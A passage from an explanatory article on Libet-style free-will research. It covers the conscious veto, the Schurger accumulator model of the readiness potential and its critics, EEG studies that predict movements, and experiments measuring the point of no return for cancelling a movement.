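Mele suggests telling people to flex at a set time unless they detect a stop signal. Since they would not know whether the signal was coming, they could really intend to flex. But then the signal, not their own choice, would determine whether they stopped. Conscious Entities' *Limits of Free Won't* (2017), a philosophy blog post, raises this problem about an experiment in which people had to stop when a light turned red. They were following a rule they had already accepted, so it is doubtful whether their stopping counts as "free won't". A proper test of Libet's proposal would need people who really intend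 to move and then choose for themselves, at the last moment, not to.

### Vetoing an urge, an intention or a decision

To veto an urge, an intention or a decision is to decide not to act on it and, for that reason, not to act. Libet used all three words for what his students became aware of, but it matters a good deal which one a person vetoes.

Suppose a student who becomes aware of wanting to flex has only an urge, and nothing has yet settled whether the student will flex. Deciding not to flex would be the student's first decision about it, and the student could equally decide to flex. Mele remarks that if people sometimes make effective decisions about whether to act on their urges, "so much the better for free will". Libet would then have underestimated conscious will by calling it a veto.

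If a student already intends to flex, stopping means changing their mind, which fits Libet's picture that conscious will can only block an action already on its way. If the brain has gone further and made a decision, the veto overturns a decision that the student never consciously made. Libet's evidence does not establish this most dramatic version of the proposal, because his students reported suppressing urges, and the participants in the preset-time experiment had probably never intended to flex.

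Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, orders these states differently, placing intentions, which are often unconscious, before decisions, which are typically conscious and more or less instantaneous. He might, for example, intend for a long time to go to Paris but decide to go only when he gets the opportunity and buys a ticket. Several intentions can compete in the brain before one leads to a decision. On this account, we should expect an unconscious intention to precede awareness, and deciding not to act on it is no more mysterious than deciding to act on it.

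### Self-control and guilt

Libet thought his proposal agreed well with traditional morality. Religious and ethical teachings commonly tell people to control themselves, and most of the Ten Commandments are prohibitions. A person who can veto an urge can obey a prohibition even when the brain produces an urge to violate it.

Libet also applied his view to guilt over urges. Former US president Jimmy Carter had admitted to lustful urges and apparently felt sinful about them, although he had not acted on them. Libet replied that such urges begin unconsciously and that nobody can consciously prevent them from appearing. He argued that a religion that condemns people for an urge alone therefore sets a standard that is physiologically impossible to meet. Practically everyone would be a sinner by that standard, and he observed that this could give the doctrine of original sin a physiological basis.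 He held people responsible for their acts because they can consciously control whether an act takes place.

This is persuasive about a thought that just comes into someone's head, but Libet applied it to any "mental intention or impulse", and intentions often don't arise that way. A man who spends a month planning a burglary, and gives up only because the owners come home early, has done much more than experience an urge. People also have some influence over which urges they get. Someone trying to stop drinking can walk home by a street without a pub. Even the Bible verse behind Carter's remark, which Libet quotes in a footnote, is about a man who looks at a woman "to lust after her", and he can stop looking.

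A larger difficulty is that morality also requires people to act. One of the Ten Commandments tells people to honour their parents, which takes more than restraint. Suppose a woman finds her neighbour collapsed on the stairs but feels no urge to call an ambulance. If conscious will can only block urges or let them through, she has no way to start the call. Libet excuses people for what they cannot consciously control, so he would apparently have to excuse her, which is hard to accept.

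Libet could reply that she can veto the urge to walk on, and keep vetoing until an urge to help arrives, much as his students let one urge pass and waited for another. But whether the neighbour got help would still depend on which urges happened to arise. A more promising reply would appeal to his distinction between deliberating about what to do and the final step of acting now. His students had consciously agreed to flex before any urge to flex appeared, and the agreement was presumably why such urges appeared at all. Similarly, a woman who has resolved to help people in trouble may find that the urge to call comes when she needs it. But then her conscious will has done more than veto, because her earlier resolution helped to start the call.

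## The readiness potential as accumulated noise

Libet and colleagues had rejected the idea that brain activity drifts until it reaches a threshold, because they thought something must push it upwards from the start of the readiness potential (RP). Almost thirty years later, *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) described how an RP could arise without such a push. In this model, when people have agreed to move at no particular time, random fluctuations in the brain determine exactly when they move.

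If the model is right, the brain decides much later than Libet thought. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of account. On an early-decision account, such as Libet's, the brain commits to moving when the RP begins. On a late-decision account, the brain commits only just before the movement, and the earlier activity is part of what leads up to it.

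### How the model works

The model comes from research on perception, where people decide, for example, which way a cloud of dots is moving. Accumulator models of such decisions add up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Libet's task offers no evidence about when to move, so Schurger and his co-authors fed their accumulator random noise and a weak constant input, which represents the pressure to move at some point in the trial. Some such pressure must exist, because none of their participants waited more than 30 seconds.

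At each small step in time, the level of activity *x* changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Level of activity, which starts each trial at zero | Varies |
| *I* | Constant input | 0.11 |
| *k* | Leak: how fast *x* drains away, in proportion to its own size | 0.5 |
| *ξ* | A new random number at each step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Varies |
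| *c* | Size of the noise | 0.1 |
| Δ*t* | Length of a step, in seconds | 0.001 |
| *β* | Threshold: the model "moves" when *x* first reaches it | 0.298 |

The noise term contains √Δ*t* because random steps partly cancel each other out, so their total grows with the square root of time.

Suppose first that there is no noise. At the start, *x* is zero, nothing leaks away, and the constant input raises *x* at a rate of 0.11 per second. As *x* grows, so does the leak. After two seconds *x* has reached about 0.14, and after five seconds about 0.20. It stops rising when the leak equals the input, which happens at

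*x* = *I*/*k* = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22.

The threshold is 0.298, so without noise the model never moves.

With noise, *x* fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*), which is 0.1 for these values. The threshold is only 0.078 above 0.22, less than one standard deviation, so an ordinary upward fluctuation will cross it sooner or later, at a time the equation does not determine. If the threshold were twice as high, it would be almost four standard deviations away, and the model would practically never produce a movement. Without the constant input, waits would also be very long, because *x* would fluctuate around zero, three standard deviations below the threshold.

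Schurger and his co-authors call the crossing of the threshold the "neural decision to move now" and compare it to tipping over the first in a row of dominoes. The row will normally fall to the end, but someone quick enough could still remove the second-to-last domino. The crossing is therefore a commitment to move that a person might, in principle, still cancel.

### How averaging produces a ramp

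Suppose many gamblers bet £1 at a time on a fair coin, and each goes home on first being £10 ahead. If their records are lined up by the moment they left and then averaged, winnings climb steadily over the last few dozen tosses. The climb appears because every record ends when the gambler has just been lucky. No gambler decided to leave when the climb began.

The same happens with *x*. If we pick out moments at which *x* stands at the threshold, after it has had time to settle around 0.22, its average value *s* seconds earlier is

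*I*/*k* + (*β* − *I*/*k*)e^(−*ks*).

This gives 0.231 four seconds before the crossing, 0.249 two seconds before and 0.267 one second before. The model in fact uses only the first crossing in each trial, so *x* must have stayed below the threshold until then, which makes the last part of the climb steeper. With the sign reversed, the result looks much like an RP.

A curve of this kind has no real beginning. Further back in time, it gets smaller until the noise in the average hides it. Libet's comparison of RP onset with W time requires an onset that marks an event in the brain, but this model has no such onset.

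### Testing the model

Sixteen people did Libet's task, pressing a button with the thumb at any time after the spot had gone once round the clock. The researchers chose *I*, *k* and *β* so that the model's waiting times matched the participants', without using the EEG. They then averaged the model's output leading up to each threshold crossing and compared the result with the RP of the 14 participants who had one. From 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds (ms) before the press, the model's curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the measured RP.

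The model's fit to the RP is impressive, even though a smooth ramp is easy to match, because the researchers had already fixed the model's values using different data, and nearby values fitted less well. One limitation is that the model treats every trial as independent, whereas participants who waited a long time in one trial tended to do so in the next. It also leaves out the last 150 ms, when the activity becomes stronger on the side opposite the moving hand and is probably part of carrying out the movement.

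The model also predicts how quickly people will respond to an unexpected signal to move when they are not already about to. If activity is always drifting towards the threshold and away from it, the signal will sometimes arrive when activity happens to be close, and the response should then be fast. The researchers tested this by playing clicks at random moments in a version of the task they named "Libetus interruptus". Participants still moved whenever they liked, but had to press at once if they heard a click.

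In the 13 people whose data the researchers could use, the voltage over the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The click was unpredictable, so nobody could have been preparing for it. Participants said "coincidence" if a click came just as they were about to move anyway, and the researchers left out those trials (about 4 per cent). If people had simply grown readier to move as time went on, fast responses would have come later in the trial than slow ones, but they did not.

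A defender of Libet might say that the brain unconsciously prepares to move several times in each trial, and that the click sometimes arrives during one of these preparations. But on Libet's view, such a preparation leads to a movement unless the person consciously stops it, and none of the participants said they kept aborting movements. Schurger and his co-authors concluded only that the RP could reflect random fluctuations, and said their study did not prove that it does.

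### Looking for fluctuations without a movement

Schmidt and colleagues proposed a different late-decision account in 2016. The brain's electrical potential constantly swings slowly between more negative and more positive phases, and the motor system may be easier to set off in the negative ones. If so, movements will tend to begin during negative swings, and averaging the signal that precedes them will again give a negative drift. The swings only make a movement more or less likely, and need not add up to a threshold.

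On either account, similar swings should also occur when no movement follows. Researchers tested this by using the average RP as a template and searching ordinary EEG for stretches that resembled it over time. They found many, but these were just as common when people were not allowed to act of their own accord as when they later did so. The matching stretches also tended to be strongest at different places on the scalp from the RP, and the researchers found similar matches in computer-generated noise. They concluded that the matches were false positives and that the real RP may be specific to self-initiated action.

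Schurger and colleagues reply that the noise in an EEG recording is about ten times larger than the RP, so a template will pick out chance resemblances in any recording, and these have nothing to do with the much weaker fluctuations in their model. This is a fair defence, but if nobody can see the fluctuations in single stretches of EEG, no result of the search could count for or against the model. They suggest recording from inside the brain instead.

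Another challenge came from a study that Schurger himself co-authored. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) asked people to wait for a target on a screen. In one condition they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in the other they skipped only when told to. The variation in EEG from trial to trial shrank more before self-chosen skips than before instructed ones. The accumulator model can reproduce this if the noise gets smaller as the action approaches.

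The 2021 article argues that a fall in variability before an action is no more proof of deliberate preparation than the RP itself was. Still, the original model had constant noise, and it was appealing because it required nothing special to happen before a movement. In a version where the brain first reduces its own noise, that reduction needs an explanation.

### Choices that matter

A person choosing between two charities has reasons to prefer one, so random fluctuations should play a smaller part in the choice than in an arbitrary one. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) used this difference to test whether the RP is a general sign of unconscious decisions. They showed 18 people the names of two non-profit organisations at a time. In some blocks of trials, participants pressed a left or right key to choose which organisation should receive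 $1,000. In others, both organisations received $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The screen and the movements were the same in both types of block, and participants always had to respond as soon as they had decided.

People took the consequential choices seriously. They needed 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second for the arbitrary choices, which made no difference to the outcome. Their choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time when the choice was consequential and 52 per cent when it was arbitrary. A clear RP came before the arbitrary choices, but the average voltage before the consequential ones was not reliably different from zero. The voltage fell significantly during the last second before arbitrary choices in 14 of the 18 people, and before consequential choices in only 5.

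The extra thinking time before consequential choices might have blurred the RP, so the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones. This cut the time difference to about 0.2 seconds, but the RP was still present only before the arbitrary choices. The signal that reflects which hand is about to move did not differ between the two kinds of choice, so people were evidently preparing to move a hand in both.

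The evidence that consequential choices have no RP is weaker than the evidence that they differ from arbitrary ones. One statistical test was inconclusive until the researchers measured the voltage from a different baseline, and it then gave moderate support for there being no RP. The task also differed from Libet's because people responded to names on a screen and could not wait for an urge. But if an RP marked an unconscious decision, it should have come before both kinds of choice.

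Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model to explain the difference. Their version has two accumulators, one for each hand, and the first to reach a threshold of 0.3 determines which hand moves. Another pair, in a different part of the brain, handles decisions based on value. For an easy consequential choice, the preferred option gets a constant input of 0.23 and the other gets 0.06, with little noise. For an easy arbitrary choice, the inputs are nearly equal, 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise is almost three times as large.

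With these values, noise plays a different role than it does in the 2012 model. Dividing each arbitrary input by its leak of 0.53 gives 0.45 and 0.40, both above the threshold, so either accumulator would reach it without noise. Noise mostly determines which hand moves and shifts the time of the movement, while the constant input ensures that a movement occurs.

### Movements and matched waits

Measuring the RP only before movements does not show how often the same activity occurs when nobody moves. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026) therefore compared trials with and without movement in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, a preprint that *eLife* published with its reviews. Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs. In manual trials they pressed a button whenever they wanted the next picture, after looking at the current one for at least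 about three seconds. In automatic trials they just watched, and the computer changed the picture after a delay taken from the same person's own viewing times. People therefore waited equally long and could expect a new picture in both kinds of trial, but moved only in the manual ones.

The researchers trained a program to tell the two kinds of trial apart from half a second of EEG at a time. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average voltage showed the usual slow drift before a button press, beginning 1.1 seconds before the press when judged by eye. But the program's score stayed close to 0.5 until about 0.1 seconds before the press. Just after the press, it rose to 0.87.

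They then repeated the analysis as earlier studies had done it, comparing EEG shortly before a press with EEG from about three seconds before the same press. The program now seemed to detect the coming movement one to two seconds earlier than in the matched comparison. To find out why, they gave it artificial data with nothing to detect, some from the 2012 accumulator and some made of slowly varying noise. Comparing late with early stretches again gave scores that climbed well above chance, while comparing matched trials gave 0.5 throughout.

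The false prediction arises because brain signals change slowly, so measurements taken a moment apart are more similar than measurements taken three seconds apart. A program can therefore learn to distinguish late measurements from early ones without learning anything about movement.

The study's main weakness is that its conclusion rests on not finding an early signal. One reviewer points out that a method that detects the large signals around a movement may still miss small ones half a second earlier, particularly with 15 participants. There are hints of such signals. Judged by eye, the average score started to rise 0.44 seconds before the press, and only under the strictest of three criteria did the rise start as late as 0.1 seconds before it. The reviewer also thinks better EEG processing might have made weak signals easier to find.

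However, the program did detect at least one fairly subtle difference. While the word "manual" or "automatic" was on the screen at the start of a trial, individual scores reached about 0.65. So the program could detect more than movement, although a signal half a second before a press could be even fainter.

The same reviewer worries that the half-second stretches blur the timing, because a score for 0.1 seconds before the press uses EEG from as early as 0.6 seconds before. This seems less serious, because the score for a slightly earlier moment used almost the same EEG and was close to chance. Whatever raised the later score probably came in the last fraction of a second.

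A second reviewer objects that the two kinds of trial differ in whether people move, not in whether they intend to, so the results are weak evidence about conscious intention. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues tried a version closer to Libet's with three more people, who waited for urges and, in automatic trials, let them pass. The scores looked similar. But nobody recorded when these urges came, so we still don't know how brain activity before an urge that someone acts on differs from activity before one they let pass.

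The result does not confirm the accumulator model either. In the worked example above, *x* averages 0.267 one second before a crossing and 0.22 at a random moment, so a perfect recording of *x* would allow slightly better than chance predictions a second ahead, even though no decision had yet been made. Scores near chance mean either that scalp EEG carries too little information to show this difference or that the model is wrong. In both cases, EEG gives no good evidence of an early commitment.

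### Earlier studies that predicted choices

Two well-known studies seemed to support Libet with better technology. Soon and colleagues (2008) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, while people pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. Patterns of brain activity predicted the choice several seconds ahead. In the other study, Fried and colleagues examined single nerve cells.

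Fried's team compared activity just before the decision with activity from earlier in the same trial, and the same comparison produced false predictions from artificial noise. Their accuracy of more than 80 per cent therefore does not show that activity in these cells had determined the decision half a second before W. Schurger and colleagues add that the build-up is clear in the averages but hard to see in individual trials. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept, however, that there might be an early commitment in single cells that EEG cannot detect, so Fried's experiment needs to be repeated with matched periods in which the patients do not move.

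The criticism affects only part of the fMRI study. To predict when a person would press a button, Soon's team too compared different moments before the same movements. But to predict which button the person would press, they compared trials that ended in a left press with trials that ended in a right press, and slow drift alone would not make these differ. The weakness of these predictions is that they were only slightly more accurate than guessing. We should expect this if brain activity slightly favours one button some seconds before the person decides, but we should expect much higher accuracy if the brain has already decided.

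In a similar study on mice, *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported predicting movements several seconds in advance. They compared activity before movements with random stretches from the same trials. Because those trials all ended in a movement, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues do not regard these stretches as an independent control.

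### How much of it is noise?

The most detailed criticism of the accumulator model comes from Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. They object that many people, including Schurger in some of his own articles, describe the model as if noise alone caused the movement. They also point out that nobody has measured this noise, which researchers infer from averaged EEG and waiting times. They do not, however, defend Libet's reading of the RP.

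Bogler and colleagues ran the 2012 model 10,000 times and added up how much each input had contributed by the time the threshold was crossed. On average, the constant input had contributed 0.7 and the noise had contributed nothing. They compare the constant input to a strong person leaning on a stuck door, and the noise to a weak person who rattles it until it springs open. Both people are needed to open the door, but the strong one does most of the pushing.

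The figure for the noise is a poor guide to its importance. The random numbers have a mean of zero, so in this model their total averages out at zero over many trials however important they are. The noise helps *x* rise in short trials and holds it back until near the end of long ones. The constant input mostly explains why the person moves at all within half a minute, but, as Bogler and colleagues agree, the noise explains why the movement comes at a particular second and not two seconds later.

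They have a stronger case against a common description of the model, in which the constant input first brings activity near the threshold and the brain then waits for a random crossing. In their simulations, 53 per cent of crossings came in the first five seconds, while *x* was on average still climbing towards 0.22, so those trials had no separate waiting stage.

The description "accumulated noise" fits a later version of the model even less well. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the original noise with noise that varies slowly, as brain activity does. He also considered that the RP might reflect the accumulator's input rather than its output. His model uses a constant input of 0.1, a leak of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256. Without noise, *x* would cross the threshold after about 2.3 seconds and settle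 at 0.1/0.6 = 0.167. Noise therefore affects when a movement occurs, but the movement would occur without it.

Bogler and colleagues also show that a model with no noise during the trial can explain the same findings. In the linear ballistic accumulator, the starting level and rate of increase vary randomly from trial to trial, but within each trial activity rises in a straight line to the threshold. This model produces realistic waiting times and fits the RP well. It also predicts the result with the clicks, because people will respond faster to a click if activity is already close to the threshold. The click experiment, which seemed to favour random fluctuations, therefore cannot distinguish them from a steady rise.

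In the ballistic model, the time of the movement is fixed several seconds in advance, before the RP begins. Bogler and colleagues call it an early-decision model and consider the dispute unsettled. They suggest that the model's rate of increase might reflect how motivated or impulsive someone is in a given trial. But it is doubtful whether drawing such a rate amounts to deciding. An impatient person at a bus stop will give up and walk sooner than a patient one, and someone who knew both well might predict when, but the impatient person has not decided to walk on arriving.

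Schurger helped with the criticism before publication, and Bogler and colleagues thank him as an "adversarial partner". His 2021 article had already defended late-decision accounts in general as simpler. An early-decision account has to explain why the brain would decide on a trivial movement and then wait a second or more to make it, and for a different time on each occasion. This argument has some force against Libet but less against the ballistic model, which explains the varying delay by the varying rate of accumulation and needs no constantly changing noise.

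Recordings from animals might decide between the models, but so far there is evidence for each. Murakami, Vicente and colleagues (2014), in *Neural antecedents of self-initiated actions in secondary motor cortex*, recorded from rats that could wait for a delayed tone or give up. Some cells increased their firing up to a constant level before a rat gave up, as an accumulator would. The firing of a second group, which the researchers took to be the accumulator's input, varied with how long the rat would wait. Bogler and colleagues point out that this second group predicted the waiting time mostly around the start of the trial, which fits a time set in advance better than noise that arrives throughout.

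A more recent preprint, *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* (2025), also favours a steady drive. It used recordings of single cells in eight brain areas of mice to predict, up to several seconds ahead, when a mouse would act. It attributes this to a drive that starts at a different level in each trial, rises at a different rate and speeds up over time. Noise makes the timing more variable, but the drive can trigger the action without it. If people's brains work the same way, the 2012 model gives noise too large a role, although its explanation of how averaging can create a ramp would still be correct.

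The noise in these models could be truly random or only unpredictable to researchers, so the models do not help settle whether determinism is true.

### What there is to cancel

Schurger and his co-authors give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. The reader put it there to drink and will pick it up sooner or later, and perhaps a random fluctuation in the brain determines exactly when. Some people may find it unsettling that such noise could set off their movements, but few of us would feel we had lost anything if it only determined when we picked up a cup. It would be different if noise determined whether someone took a bribe, but the experiment with the charities suggests that consequential choices depend much more on what people value.

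Whether Libet's veto cancels a decision depends on when the brain commits to moving. Suppose a student feels an urge to flex, lets it pass and sits still. On Libet's account, the brain had decided to flex several hundred milliseconds before the urge, and the student overturned that decision. On the accumulator account, *x* had risen to perhaps 0.26 but had not reached the threshold, so there was not yet a decision to cancel. *x* might have crossed the threshold in the next second, or fallen back without the student doing anything.

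On this account, people cancel a commitment only if they stop after the threshold has been crossed. Schurger and his colleagues place the crossing about 150 ms before the button press. If people can no longer stop themselves in roughly the last 200 ms, there may be almost no time to cancel a commitment, and nearly all successful stopping would happen before people were committed.

A veto has a larger role in the ballistic model, because the activity was rising towards the threshold and would have reached it at a definite time. A student who refrains during the rise has prevented a movement that would otherwise have happened. But the student has stopped a build-up of activity, and neither the RP nor the model is enough to show that this build-up was the brain's decision.

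In the accumulator model, a person might also be able to refrain without catching each urge as it comes. The constant input presumably depends on the student having agreed to flex from time to time. Consciously giving up on the task might remove that input, and *x* would then sink back towards zero, which is three standard deviations below the threshold instead of less than one.

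## How late a movement can still be cancelled

Libet did not measure his deadline for a veto, which he put at 50 milliseconds (ms) before the muscle burst. Later researchers looked for the point of no return, the latest moment at which someone can still cancel a movement. They gave people a signal to stop at different moments before a movement and looked for the latest signal that people could still obey.

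The point of no return depends on what counts as cancelling. Someone whose calf muscle has tensed may still keep their foot off a button, so the point of no return is later for the press than for the muscle burst. It also depends on how people learn that they should stop, because seeing a red light and responding to it takes time.

### A race between going and stopping

Researchers usually study stopping with the stop-signal task. The person has to respond as fast as possible to a "go" signal, such as an arrow on a screen. In a minority of trials, a "stop" signal appears a short delay after the "go" signal, and the person has to hold the response back. Stopping gets harder as the delay gets longer.

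The time it takes to stop a response can't be measured directly, because a successful stop leaves no response to time. In 1984, Logan and Cowan addressed this by treating each trial as a race between two independent processes. The go signal starts a "go" process, and the stop signal starts a "stop" process. If the go process finishes first, the person responds. On this model, researchers can use the failed stops to estimate how long stopping takes.

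Suppose the stop signal comes 250 ms after the go signal, and a woman fails to stop in 40 per cent of such trials. According to the model, these are the trials in which her go process happened to be fast. In trials without a stop signal, the fastest 40 per cent of her responses took less than 460 ms. The stop process must therefore have finished about 460 ms after the go signal, since it lost to anything faster and beat anything slower. It started at 250 ms, so it took

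460 − 250 = 210 ms.

With a delay of 300 ms, she might fail to stop in 60 per cent of trials. If the fastest 60 per cent of her ordinary responses took less than 510 ms, the estimate is again 210 ms. In general, her stopping time is *q*(*p*) − *d*, where *d* is the delay, *p* is the proportion of trials at that delay in which she fails to stop, and *q*(*p*) is the response time below which a proportion *p* of her ordinary responses fall.

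The calculation assumes that the stop signal does not change the speed of the go process, and it can go wrong if people hold back to see whether a stop signal is coming. Ramawat, Marc and colleagues (2024) discouraged such waiting in *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* by rejecting any response slower than a second. Nineteen people rested a finger on a mouse button and lifted it when an arrow appeared. In 30 per cent of trials a stop sign followed, and they had to keep the button down. In most of these trials, the delay between the arrow and the stop sign grew by 50 ms after each successful stop and shrank by 50 ms after each failed one. Responses took 572 ms on average in ordinary trials and 479 ms when people failed to stop, as we would expect if only the faster go processes win the race against the stop process.

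### Stopping a movement that nobody prompted

In the stop-signal task, the experimenter knows when the person starts preparing to respond, but has to guess when the movement is self-initiated. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in Berlin used the readiness potential (RP) to improve this guess. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review from the same group, describes their method.

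Ten people each played a game against a computer. The player sat facing a light on a screen, with a button on the floor. Pressing the button while the light was green won a point, and pressing it after the light turned red lost one. An electrode on the calf recorded when the muscle became active.

The game had three stages. In the first, the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier, a program that learned to recognise when a movement was coming. In the second and third stages, the classifier read the EEG live and turned the light red whenever it predicted a movement.

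| What happened | Random red lights | Red lights set off by the EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Player pressed while the light was green | About two-thirds of trials | About one-third |
| Player pressed after the light turned red | Very rare | About 20 per cent |
| Calf muscle became active after a prediction, but the player stopped before pressing | Very rare | About 15 per cent |
| Light turned red and the player showed no sign of moving | Most of the rest | Most of the rest |

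The researchers then compared when the light turned red with when the muscle burst began. When players pressed the button on red, the light had nearly always changed after the burst began. When they started to move but stopped before pressing, it had changed earlier, from about 200 ms before the burst onwards. Players hardly ever started to move if the light had changed more than 200 ms before the movement was due. The researchers therefore put the point of no return at about 200 ms before the burst, although the RP had started more than a second before it. They expect the exact moment to vary from trial to trial.

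This conclusion depends on trials in which the player did not move. If the light turned red and the player stayed still, the player may have cancelled a movement, or the classifier may have wrongly predicted one. To find out how early the classifier could detect movements, the researchers kept the light green in 40 per cent of trials in the last two stages and only recorded when it would have turned red. Many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before the player moved. When the light did turn red that early, the expected movements did not occur, so the players had presumably cancelled them.

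Another possible explanation is that some of the early silent predictions were false alarms that happened to come before a movement. The classifier was trained to tell EEG before a movement from EEG before the trial began, and in the later slideshow experiment, comparisons of this kind produced false predictions from artificial noise. If a red light had come on at the moment of a false alarm, the player would have sat still without having to cancel anything.

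The researchers had a partial answer to this worry. Certain EEG rhythms weaken before and during movement, and this weakening comes from a different source in the brain than the RP. They found the weakening in trials where a prediction of movement had turned the light red and the player sat still, but not after the random red lights of the first stage. At least some of the players had therefore been preparing to move, though the evidence does not show that they had decided to. On the accumulator account, the activity might have been rising towards the threshold but not yet reached it.

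### Obeying a red light

The experiment shows how late people can obey a signal, but because the players were following a rule, it does not show how late people can veto a movement by their own choice. The players also did not have to be aware of an intention before stopping.

Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, gives the example of a pedestrian who is about to cross a road and stops herself when a car appears. He calls this ability "volitional" inhibition but adds that the word does not imply conscious participation. The players stopped in much the same way as the pedestrian.

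Schultze-Kraft and colleagues adopted Libet's word "veto". In *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, a critical discussion of their study, Reimer points out that many had criticised Libet's veto for implying that an immaterial mind intervenes in the brain. Explaining the button game doesn't require that assumption. The red light affects the brain through the eyes, like any other visual stimulus, and whatever stops the foot can be ordinary brain activity.

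Even with these limits, the result weakens an argument against free will that Mele describes in his chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020). Its first premise is that in experiments like Libet's, the process leading to a movement passes the point of no return between 550 ms and several seconds before the muscles move, well before the person decides. If the same is true of all decisions, and no decision made after such a point is free, then probably no decisions to act are free. Mele disputes the first premise. If people can still hold back a movement 300 ms before it is due, the process did not pass the point of no return when the RP began.

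Mele also remarks that if determinism is true, the point of no return for everything comes very early. The Berlin researchers measured something different. In a deterministic world, the distant past would also have fixed whether the light turned red and whether the player obeyed it. The 200 ms figure means only that a player would have stopped if the light had changed before then, which could be true whether or not determinism is.

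The experiment has a practical lesson for machines that act on brain signals. Blankertz and colleagues also describe a study in which 18 people in a driving simulator followed another car at 100 km/h and had to brake hard when it did. A system that read the drivers' EEG and muscle activity could have started braking about 130 ms earlier, shortening the stopping distance by about 3.7 metres. But a driver may start to brake and then see that it would be better to swerve. If the car has already braked in response to the first brain signal, the driver has lost the chance to swerve. The researchers therefore advise against using that signal to trigger any critical action.

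### Movements that stop after they have started

In *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement*, a comment on the Berlin study, Uithol and Schurger (2016) ask when during the readiness potential the brain commits to moving. They also ask whether a movement becomes "ballistic" at some point, meaning that it can no longer be aborted even though it has not yet begun.

The results suggest that only the start of a movement becomes ballistic. When the light changed in the last 200 ms before the burst, players could not keep the calf muscle from becoming active. In about 15 per cent of trials, however, they stopped the foot before it pressed the button. These are the clearest vetoes in the experiment, because the movement was visibly under way and would otherwise have ended in a press. The proportion of movements that players could abort fell gradually as the light changed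 later.

Ramawat and colleagues followed this more closely, using a sensor on the mouse button that continuously recorded how hard the finger was pressing. In ordinary trials, the force began to drop 451 ms after the arrow, about 120 ms before the button came up. In some trials with a stop sign, the force began to drop but then recovered, and the button stayed down. Participants averaged 42 such trials, compared with 129 in which the finger never began to lift, so they had already begun the movement in about a quarter of successful stops.

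The researchers suggest that the point of no return in their task is a level of force. When the force was falling fastest, it was below about 0.7 newtons in trials that ended with the button coming up, and still above about 1 newton (roughly the weight of a small apple) in trials where people recovered. People were also more likely to stop successfully when they had been pressing harder at the start, because the finger then took longer to let go.

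This threshold may be due more to the button than to the brain. A mouse button springs up when the finger presses too lightly to hold it down, and the researchers counted a stop as successful only if the button stayed down, so successful stops were bound to involve more force. Still, the role of starting force shows that how late someone can stop depends on the state of the finger as well as on how fast the brain reacts.

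### Giving people permission not to move

None of these experiments let people stop for reasons of their own. Shum, Galang and Brass (2024) came closer in *Using a Veto paradigm to investigate the decision models* by adding to Libet's task a choice about whether to act. They compared this "Veto Libet task" with the classical one, in which people choose only when to move. The experiment ran online, so it recorded how long people waited and the W times they reported, but not brain activity.

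Their prediction came from a model they describe in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (2025). As in the accumulator model, a brain signal builds up towards a threshold, but this model has two. When the signal reaches the first threshold, the person becomes aware of an intention to move. When it reaches the second, the point of no return, the movement follows. If the signal falls back below the first threshold before reaching the second, the person has vetoed the movement.

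Shum and her co-authors expected the signal to build up more slowly when people knew they could choose not to move. For illustration, suppose the signal rises steadily from zero, with the intention coming at a first threshold of 80 and the movement at a second threshold of 100. If the signal rises at 100 units a second, the intention comes after 0.8 seconds and the movement after 1 second, a gap of 0.2 seconds. At 80 units a second, they come after 1 second and 1.25 seconds, a gap of 0.25 seconds. People should therefore wait longer before moving and report a W time further ahead of the movement. The results broadly supported both predictions.

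This fits late-decision accounts better than Libet's. On the two-threshold model, people are still deciding whether to move while the signal builds up, and a veto is one way for this process to end. If the brain had already decided to move when the RP began, and a veto were a separate step at the very end, it isn't obvious why the option of a veto would slow the whole process.

But other explanations would also fit. People who are told that they may refrain could become more hesitant, which would lengthen the wait under almost any theory. They might also watch more carefully for an intention they may want to cancel, and so notice it sooner even if the signal rises at the same rate. A brain recording might help distinguish these explanations.

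It is also unclear what the signal consists of. The 2025 experiment tested whether sensations from the hand contribute to it. The researchers had 78 people hold a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C before doing the classical task, assuming that numbness would weaken the signal and delay the movement. The cold water made no difference to waiting times or W times. The researchers think that sensations from the hand may matter less than they had expected, or that the water may not have been cold enough.

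### Why there might be a threshold at all

The 2012 accumulator model has a threshold because its designers included one, but a 2025 computer simulation suggests how a threshold might arise by itself. In *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action*, Noble, Griffin and Garagnani used a network with six areas modelled on parts of the human cortex that deal with sensation and movement. During training, the network had formed 12 circuits, each linking a perception with an action. The cells within a circuit excite one another, so activity in some of them tends to spread to the rest.

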